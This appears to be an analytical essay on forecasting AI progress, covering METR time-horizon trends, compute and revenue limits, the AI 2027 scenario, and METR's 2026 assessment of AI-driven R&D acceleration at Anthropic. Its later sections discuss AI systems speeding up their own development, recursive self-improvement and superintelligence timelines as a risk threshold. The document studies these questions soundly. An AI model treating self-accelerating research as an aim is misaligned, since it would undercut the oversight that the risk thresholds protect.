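The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a 2026 panel's forecasts of METR's highest 80% time horizon at the end of that year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, whose 80% horizon Naam reads as about four hours. By that reading, the model exceeded all three year-end medians within three weeks of the survey opening.

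The median expert on the same panel expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the public by 2037. GPT-6 Astra may already be close. Its 50% horizon was about a work week in September 2026. In METR's original results, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which would put Astra's 80% horizon at 7 to 10 hours. If the ratio were closer to the 11 measured for Claude Opus 4.5, it would be under four hours.

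### Extending a fitted trend

Statistical extrapolation avoids some of these problems because it does not depend on anyone's opinion about what is plausible. Grace and colleagues, defending their first survey, admitted that political experts in a long-running study had predicted less accurately than crude extrapolation. They hoped AI experts would do better by using the regular trends in their own field.

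In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen tested how well training compute predicts benchmark scores. He fitted curves to the scores of smaller language models and extended the curves to predict the scores of models trained with ten times as much compute. The typical error was 6 percentage points for the average over BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks, and 18 points for single tasks. Averages are easier to predict because a sudden jump on one task changes them little. Ho and colleagues also cite Owen's finding that extrapolation works worst before a benchmark's scores start to rise steeply.

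Owen's test was easier than real forecasting in one respect, because he knew how much compute the larger models had used. Someone predicting next year's scores must also predict how much compute developers will buy and how well they will use it.

Ho and colleagues tested their capability scale by fitting a line to the scores of the best models up to the start of September 2024. The line slightly underpredicted progress over the following year. They chose that date because it was the hardest possible one, just before the first reasoning models, and every model that later set a record in their data was a reasoning model. The test therefore measures the trend's error after one known surprise rather than its typical error.

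Their forecast from late 2025 is a fairer test, because they couldn't have known the outcome. They expected the record to keep rising by 0.55 units a year, or about 13 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Starting from GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025, that rate gives about 164 for September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 166, so the forecast was again slightly low, but the gap is smaller than the likely error in the scores.

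METR's time horizons gave a larger miss. METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 60 minutes in February 2025, and the long-run doubling time was 207 days. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days later, so the trend predicted a horizon of

60 minutes × 2^(346/207) ≈ 191 minutes ≈ 3.2 hours

METR measured about 12 hours, nearly four times as long. At the old rate, the horizon would not have reached that length until March 2027.

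The 60-minute measurement for Claude 3.7 Sonnet predates METR's March 2026 correction to its curve fitting, while the 12-hour measurement for Claude Opus 4.6 includes it. The correction lowered recent models' measurements by at most 20%. If it lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by that much, the starting point would be 48 minutes and the forecast about 2.5 hours, which would widen the gap between the forecast and the result. Using uncorrected values for both models would also widen the gap, because the uncorrected figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 14 hours.

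Measurement noise matters more. Extending the trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's interval of 32 to 106 minutes gives a forecast of 1.7 to 5.6 hours, which barely overlaps Claude Opus 4.6's interval of 5 to 66 hours. With METR's adjustment for noisy human times and only the private tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. The trend was still below that, but by less than one doubling.

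A forecaster could have done better in early 2025 by fitting the trend only to recent models. The 143-day doubling time that Kwa and colleagues estimated for 2024 gives a forecast of 5.4 hours, though few people would have relied on it confidently at the time because it was based on so few models. The 89-day doubling time gives nearly 15 hours, but it wasn't available then because METR calculated it from models released up to November 2025.

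Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, compares the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, with the faster trend since 2024. It was slightly above the trend line at 50% success, but well within the margin of error, and on the line or slightly below it at 80%. Whether the result counts as a surprise therefore depends mostly on which start date is used for the trend.

Todd also forecast that Claude Mythos Preview would have an 80% horizon of around six hours. He based this on an internal capability index that Anthropic publishes, which correlates well with METR's horizons. Naam's reading was about four hours, a third lower. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel had underestimated the same model that spring.

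### Forecasts that ran too fast

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, progress the scenario expected in 12 months would take about 18. Most of the qualitative predictions for 2025, which described what AI agents would be like to use, were roughly on schedule.

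The scenario forecast that agents would score 65% by mid-2025 on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer use. Claude Opus 4.5 passed that level in November, about five months late. The scenario also forecast 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, when the best scores were about 75%. By February 2026, the best score was 80.9%. But if the faulty problems found in OpenAI's audit cap the score at about 84%, no agent could have met the forecast.

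The people who made the predictions also graded them, but they had little to gain from reporting that progress was slower than in their scenario. A more important limitation is that the grading covers less than a year. Several of the scenario's authors also expected its main events to happen later than 2027, so it was not a median forecast, and they already thought slower progress was likely.

Other forecasts also predicted faster change than occurred. Extending OpenAI's 2018 compute trend to 2025 gives a figure about 33,000 times too high. Researchers projected in 2022 that high-quality text would run out before 2026, but it did not. Carmakers missed their target dates for driverless cars by years.

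### Whether the errors lean one way

Forecasts have mostly underestimated the pace of progress on work done entirely on a computer with easily checked answers, such as mathematics, exam questions and programming. They have mostly overestimated it for robots, self-driving cars, resistance to deliberate tricks, and the growth of inputs such as compute. *AI 2027* is an exception because it overestimated the pace for software too. A general correction, such as moving every date two years earlier, would improve the forecasts for mathematics but worsen those for robots that do laundry.

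It is harder to say whether forecasts get worse over longer periods, because a forecast made in 2016 for 2050 can be proved wrong by 2026 only if the event comes early. The Putnam forecast was about 25 years too late, but if AI doesn't write a best-selling novel until 2080, the forecast of 2049 will be decades too early. Counting only settled long-range forecasts would therefore show a bias towards slow progress even if there were none. The nine milestones due by 2026 avoid this problem, and they were split evenly between early and late.

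The misses are also strongly correlated. Steinhardt's MATH and MMLU forecasts, the olympiad forecasts and the Putnam forecast all failed because language models became good at mathematics and exams faster than people expected. They amount to one or two surprises, and counting them as a dozen separate errors would make a reader much too confident that the next surprise will go the same way.

Selection also affects the record. People remember spectacular misses, and researchers tend to write forecasting questions about benchmarks that developers are already trying to beat. Progress can be slower on tasks that few laboratories care about, such as playing Angry Birds. People are therefore most likely to check forecasts about the tasks where fast progress is most likely, which would make forecasters look too cautious even if they were right about AI in general.

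The fairest test would grade every forecast on a list fixed in advance. The 20 milestones that researchers in 2016 expected within ten years come close to such a list, since the ten years ended in mid-2026. But many of them would be hard to judge. For example, one requires a machine to handle telephone banking as well as a human operator "without annoying customers more than humans".

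## Arguments about whether the rates will continue

Two measurements of a quantity, however accurate, give only its average rate of change between the two dates. Many curves pass through the same two points but can be far apart a few years later. The table shows four curves for an invented quantity that was 10 in 2015 and 25 in 2025.

| Curve | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve with a ceiling of 30 | 10 | 18.4 | 25 | 28.2 |
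| Straight line | 10 | 17.5 | 25 | 32.5 |
| Exponential | 10 | 15.8 | 25 | 39.5 |
| Hyperbola | 10 | 14.3 | 25 | 100 |

The hyperbola is

quantity = 166.7 / (16.67 − t)

where t is the number of years since 2015. The bottom of the fraction reaches zero in 2031, when the quantity becomes infinite. Nothing real does that, so anyone who fits a hyperbola is predicting faster and faster growth until something outside the formula stops it.

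In 2020 the highest and lowest curves are only 4 units apart, but by 2030 they are 72 apart. A measurement in 2020 would have to be accurate to within less than one unit to identify the right curve, and real capability scores are much noisier than that. Even with scores for many models, Epoch AI could not distinguish a single change of pace from continuous acceleration.

The average rate also depends on the dates chosen, as it does for METR's time horizons. The best ECI score rose about 10 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but about 16 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5, because Claude 3 Opus came out 11 months after GPT-4 with almost the same score.

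Before-and-after comparisons also tend to use striking examples, such as image generation, Go and competition mathematics. These examples are chosen because they changed so much, so they overstate how much AI improved on average. A fair list would include tasks where AI improved less, such as folding laundry and playing Angry Birds. Striking examples are also a poor guide to the next decade, because an ability that has improved enormously may have little room left to improve. The ImageNet error rate, for example, could fall by only 2.25 more percentage points after 2017.

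A better argument identifies what caused the growth and asks whether those causes will continue.

### Growth from compute and growth from methods

The capability scale of Ho and colleagues, which underlies the ECI, allows a simple version of this argument:

yearly gain in capability = k × ln(g) + Δb

Here g is the factor by which training compute grows in a year, k is the return on compute, and Δb is the yearly gain from better methods and data. With k = 0.168 and fivefold growth, compute contributes 0.168 × 1.61 = 0.27 units a year. They estimate that methods and data contribute about 0.30 for the most capable models. The total of 0.57 is close to the 0.55 they measured. But they calculated Δb by subtracting the effect of compute from the same scores, so this agreement doesn't confirm the formula.

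The formula can be used to estimate what would happen if compute grew more slowly. The middle column below shows the result if methods keep improving at the same pace, and the last column shows the result if their improvement slows in proportion to ln(g).

| Growth in compute per year | Yearly gain if methods don't slow | Yearly gain if methods slow too |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 3 times | 0.48 | 0.39 |
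| 2 times | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| none | 0.30 | 0 |

On the ECI scale, 0.57 units is about 14 points, 0.41 is about 10, and 0.24 is about 6.

Cutting compute growth from fivefold to twofold would slow progress from the measured 0.55 units a year to 0.44 if k is 0.12, or to 0.37 if k is 0.20. The uncertainty in k matters less here than one might expect, because a lower k means that more of the measured progress came from methods.

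More importantly, better methods may themselves depend on compute, because researchers find them by running experiments that take a lot of it. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and two colleagues turned this argument into a model of METR's time horizons. They assumed that spending on compute also drives algorithmic progress. Since both compute and time horizons had grown at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, they concluded that the growth of horizons must be proportional to the growth of compute. With OpenAI's own projections for compute, their model has AI reaching a one-month horizon at 80% success seven years later than simple extrapolation would suggest. The model assumes that AI systems will not improve their own software quickly enough to make up for slower growth in compute.

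The last column of the table follows the same logic and is probably too pessimistic. The best models have improved about twice as fast since early 2024, even though many of the leading final training runs were no larger than before. Taken literally, the formula attributes 0.08 units a year to methods before the speedup and 0.42 after it. Methods may have improved five times as fast, but part of the increase probably came from spending more inference compute on each answer, which the formula counts as better methods. Either way, someone who fitted the formula before 2024 and assumed steady progress in methods would have missed the speedup.

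### Limits on money, chips, power and time

If the cost of the largest clusters keeps tripling every year from about $10 billion in 2025, the largest in 2030 will cost about $2.4 trillion. That is roughly 27 times the $90.4 billion that Anthropic and its selling shareholders hoped to raise in November 2026, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

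Anthropic's finances show how much the current rate depends on further revenue growth. The company earned $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and disclosed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing and much of it spread over the years to 2045. It must pay $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that revenue grew 145% from the first quarter to the second and 45% from the second to the third. With the nine-month total, those rates imply third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion, or $67 billion a year. If revenue stopped growing, it would not cover the $70.7 billion due, which does not include salaries.

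But 45% a quarter is still more than fourfold growth a year. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold yearly rate in early 2026. Revenue growth at these rates could support hardware costs that triple each year. Falling prices make this growth harder to sustain, because customers must use far more AI just to keep revenue level. According to Morningstar figures in Hürriyet Daily News, the price of processing the same amount of text at the same level of performance fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents.

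The supply of chips limits how large training runs can grow. At the end of 2025, the world had perhaps 14 million H100-equivalents in operation. If all of them had been used for one training run for 100 days at a third of their peak speed, they could have done about 4 × 10^28 FLOP, or 80 times the compute used to train Grok 4. If the largest run grows fivefold a year while the supply of computing power grows 2.5-fold, this gap halves every year. A single run could never use every chip, because companies need most of them to serve customers and run experiments. If the limit is a tenth of the world's capacity, the gap was eightfold at the end of 2025 and would close in three years at these growth rates.

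In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with electricity and chip production as the tightest limits. That is 400 times the compute used for Grok 4, so compute would have to triple each year to reach it by the end of 2030. Even this fairly optimistic estimate implies a slowdown from the fivefold annual growth since 2020. By the table above, capability would grow by 0.39 to 0.48 units a year. Developers are already looking beyond the public grid for power. Observer relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had agreed to commit $3.4 billion to gas-fired generators. Reuters could not verify the report.

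Training runs also can't keep getting longer. A developer that wants the best possible model by a certain date can start now, or wait for better chips and methods and train for less time. Suppose chips and methods together improve by a factor of e^r a year, and the number of chips is fixed. A run of L years that ends on the chosen date then gives

effective compute ∝ L × e^(−r × L)

The best length for a training run, L, is 1/r, where r is the combined annual growth rate, continuously compounded, of chip cost-effectiveness and the efficiency of methods. If chips become 30% more cost-effective and methods three times as efficient each year, r is ln(1.3) + ln(3) = 1.36, and the best length is about nine months. Faster progress in methods shortens the best run, which removes longer runs as a way to increase training compute.

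Reasoning models let developers use more compute for reinforcement learning and inference, but these approaches also have limits. In 2025, Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, compared the two using OpenAI's published charts. By his reading, an improvement that took 100 times as much inference compute would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. Developers could afford large increases while reinforcement learning was a tiny share of training compute, but each further increase adds heavily to the total. Inference compute is more effective by this comparison, but someone must pay for it again with every answer.

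These limits make it likely that growth in training compute will slow before 2030. They don't show when capability progress will slow, because developers can still find methods that need less compute or use more compute for inference.

### New methods in place of exhausted ones

People who expect steady growth can point out that AI has run into limits before. Labelling pictures was expensive, so researchers turned to text, which needed no labels. When larger pretraining runs became very expensive, researchers used reinforcement learning to build reasoning models. Each method improved quickly and then gave smaller returns, but the next one arrived soon enough to keep overall progress going.

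A series of S-curves can add up to a nearly straight line if new curves keep arriving at about the same rate. The record ECI score shows something like this pattern, rising at a steady pace since September 2024 even though developers changed how they divided their compute between pretraining, post-training and inference.

AI progress has continued past particular bottlenecks, but that is no reason to expect the next method always to arrive in time. Airliners became much faster as jet engines replaced propellers, then stayed at roughly the same speed for more than half a century because flying faster cost too much. AI progress also looks smoother in retrospect than it did at the time. In the year after GPT-4, when progress was flat, nobody could have known that reasoning models would follow.

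Companies spent rapidly growing sums on researchers and experiments to find earlier methods. If good ideas become harder to find, steady progress requires more and more research effort, and progress will slow when that effort stops growing. AI systems could supply some of the extra effort, which could keep progress steady or make it faster.

### AI systems in AI research

Anthropic has published figures on how AI contributes to AI development. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's staff merged eight times as much code per person per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the number of lines of code, not their quality.

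Kwa (2026) tried to work out what eight times as much code implies for research. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, he concludes, coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output at Anthropic. A simple formula shows how a large rise in code can produce a smaller rise in research:

research output = code^s × other work^(1 − s)

Here, s measures how much research depends on code. If s is a third and other work stays constant, eight times as much code doubles research output. If only half of that code is useful, the gain falls to about 1.6 times. Kwa presents his conclusion as a personal opinion that others at METR disagree with, and only Claude checked his mathematics.

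Surveys of staff are weaker evidence. METR (2026) recommended that Anthropic use larger samples, different wording and more detailed answer options in its surveys of how staff used AI. METR agreed with the company that Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 posed very little catastrophic risk from automated research, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report.

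### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR then investigated Anthropic from inside and published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined internal data and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The data covered benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR did not ask to test the unreleased models itself.

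In its main measurement, which uses Anthropic's version of the ECI (AECI), METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also considered evidence other than benchmarks, and most of the staff who worked on the assessment concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

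The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. The size of the acceleration therefore depends partly on the choice of scale, as it does for the public ECI.

The estimate also depends on which developers and years are compared. When METR included models from every developer, the rate rose only 1.4-fold. METR suggests that the increase was smaller because earlier scores may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's models, or because Anthropic may have tuned its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors did. It also acknowledges that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, some of the doubling could be Anthropic catching up, which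 wouldn't speed up progress in the industry's best models by the same amount.

Public scores allow a rough check. On the ECI, Anthropic's best models gained about 14 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4.5, then about 18 points a year to Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, which is about 1.3 times the earlier rate. This comparison uses only three models, whose scores are uncertain by several points, and it leaves out models Anthropic hadn't released.

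The unreleased models have a large effect on METR's estimate. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models, numbered 2 to 4, which finished training in July, August to September, and September to October. Outsiders who see only released models may therefore notice an acceleration months late.

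### A single jump or a lasting change

On its podcast, the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours discusses Toby Ord's objection to the result. The objection concerns Claude Mythos, a model that came from a much larger training run. Ord argues that such a run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for the jump, he finds progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers comes from a different calculation, and the match is a coincidence.

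A one-off jump can easily look like a lasting acceleration. If scores normally rise 14 points a year and one model adds an extra 6, that year's gain is 20 points, or 1.4 times the usual rate. The next year's gain would return to 14 points if the extra was a one-off, but stay at 20 if the trend had accelerated. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that Mythos Preview's gain might likewise be temporary if it came from unusually large training compute.

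METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This doesn't fully answer Ord, since compute can grow steadily on average but reach customers in uneven steps, with one very large model after several smaller ones. The models after Mythos are more useful evidence, and Brinsa reports that the newer unreleased ones made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump. But they cover only a few months, a short period for measuring a rate of progress.

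Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the benchmark trend was not METR's main reason for its conclusion, but just the part of its reasoning that Anthropic did not redact. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, used public data to test whether Anthropic was only catching up with other companies. According to 80,000 Hours, he expected to cast doubt on METR's result but ended up convinced by it. Ord's reading of the public scores remains reasonable, and outsiders can't tell how far the redacted evidence outweighs it.

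### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR's best guess, which it considers very uncertain, is that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. If Anthropic is progressing twice as fast as before, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, and progress without it would be 1.2 times the old rate. The driver formula suggests that if compute supplied half the earlier gains and its growth didn't speed up, gains from methods and data would have to triple for total progress to double.

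The acceleration began around when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours at a time, which suggests that AI played a role. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that AI assistance had led them to try far more ideas. But another said hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup, and METR thinks that factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed.

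In informal Slack polls, staff reported on average that the strongest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these polls as very loose evidence. Even if the answers were accurate, a researcher who prepares experiments 12 times as fast still has to wait for the training runs to finish, and many of the experiments will fail.

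METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though staff described early signs that this might change soon. The current speedup therefore comes mostly from people working with AI, and its size depends partly on how well they choose what to try.

The evidence is strongest for well-specified tasks whose answers a program can check, and METR doesn't know how far the faster progress extends to other work. METR says the estimate could be too high, partly because the index focuses on checkable tasks. METR says it could also be too low, because some growth rates may have risen again recently, further automation may already be speeding up research, and the index has sometimes understated gains in real use.

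### What Anthropic removed and later disclosed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers therefore can't check the 80% attribution or METR's view of the coming year.

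Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to move faster. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a report in the coming weeks with Anthropic's own analysis of its rate of progress.

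Bot Mutiny notes two other limits on the study's independence. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety. One member of the METR team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. It is hard to say which way Anthropic's interests would bias the result. Reporting fast progress could attract investors before a share sale, but it could also oblige the company to take costly safety measures.

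The safety measures depend on whether AI speeds up progress enough to fit two years' worth into one, a threshold Anthropic set for itself. Its public risk report in August 2026 put the speedup below that level. METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. According to Brinsa, the private report said its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a factor above 2 was plausible.

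METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgment that the public report understated the acceleration. 80,000 Hours later reported that Anthropic had acknowledged in a filing for its share sale that it had crossed the threshold, based on both its current pace and its expectations for the next models. The acknowledgement makes a roughly twofold speedup more credible, but it comes from the company that holds the data, so it isn't an independent measurement.

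### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Even if AI has doubled the pace of research at one company, progress may not keep accelerating. Suppose each new generation of AI makes research s times as fast, but the next improvement of the same size takes d times as much work. Then

time for the next step = time for the last step × (d / s)

| Case | s | d | Length of four successive steps, in months |
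|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas get harder slowly | 1.5 | 1.2 | 12, 9.6, 7.7, 6.1 |
| The two effects balance | 1.5 | 1.5 | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| Ideas get harder quickly | 1.5 | 1.8 | 12, 14.4, 17.3, 20.7 |

In the top row, each step takes 80% as long as the last, so an unlimited number of steps would take only 12 / (1 − 0.8) = 60 months. Like the hyperbola, this can't literally happen, because chips, electricity and experiment time would eventually limit progress. In the bottom row, AI also makes research 50% faster with each generation, but progress still slows down.

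A speedup can also happen once and then hold steady. If AI saves researchers half their time this year but later models save no more, each step of progress will take less time than before, then stay at that length as long as ideas don't get harder to find. One measured doubling is consistent with a one-time speedup, further acceleration, or a later slowdown.

Waiting for experiments could put a much lower limit on how much AI speeds up research. If half of a project's time goes to training runs that AI can't shorten, even AI that did everything else instantly would only double the pace.

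The share of time isn't fixed, since AI may help researchers choose better experiments or learn the same thing from smaller ones. METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would stop further progress within 12 months. METR is not confident in this assessment, which changed several times as it learned more, and Anthropic redacted much of the detail.

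Several forecasters have nevertheless changed their expectations a great deal. Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and he now says the report made him think superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is much more likely within one to two years. These changes show how much the report surprised people who follow the subject closely, but they mostly reflect the same evidence and shouldn't count as separate support.

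80,000 Hours describes a possible sequence in which two years of progress take one year, then six months, then three months, then six weeks. Each generation of models would have to speed up research at least twice as much as the next improvement increases the work. METR's public findings don't measure the speedup or the increase in work. Successive models after October 2026 will provide a better test if their scores are comparable and their completion dates are public, because the sequence requires the time between equal gains to keep shrinking.
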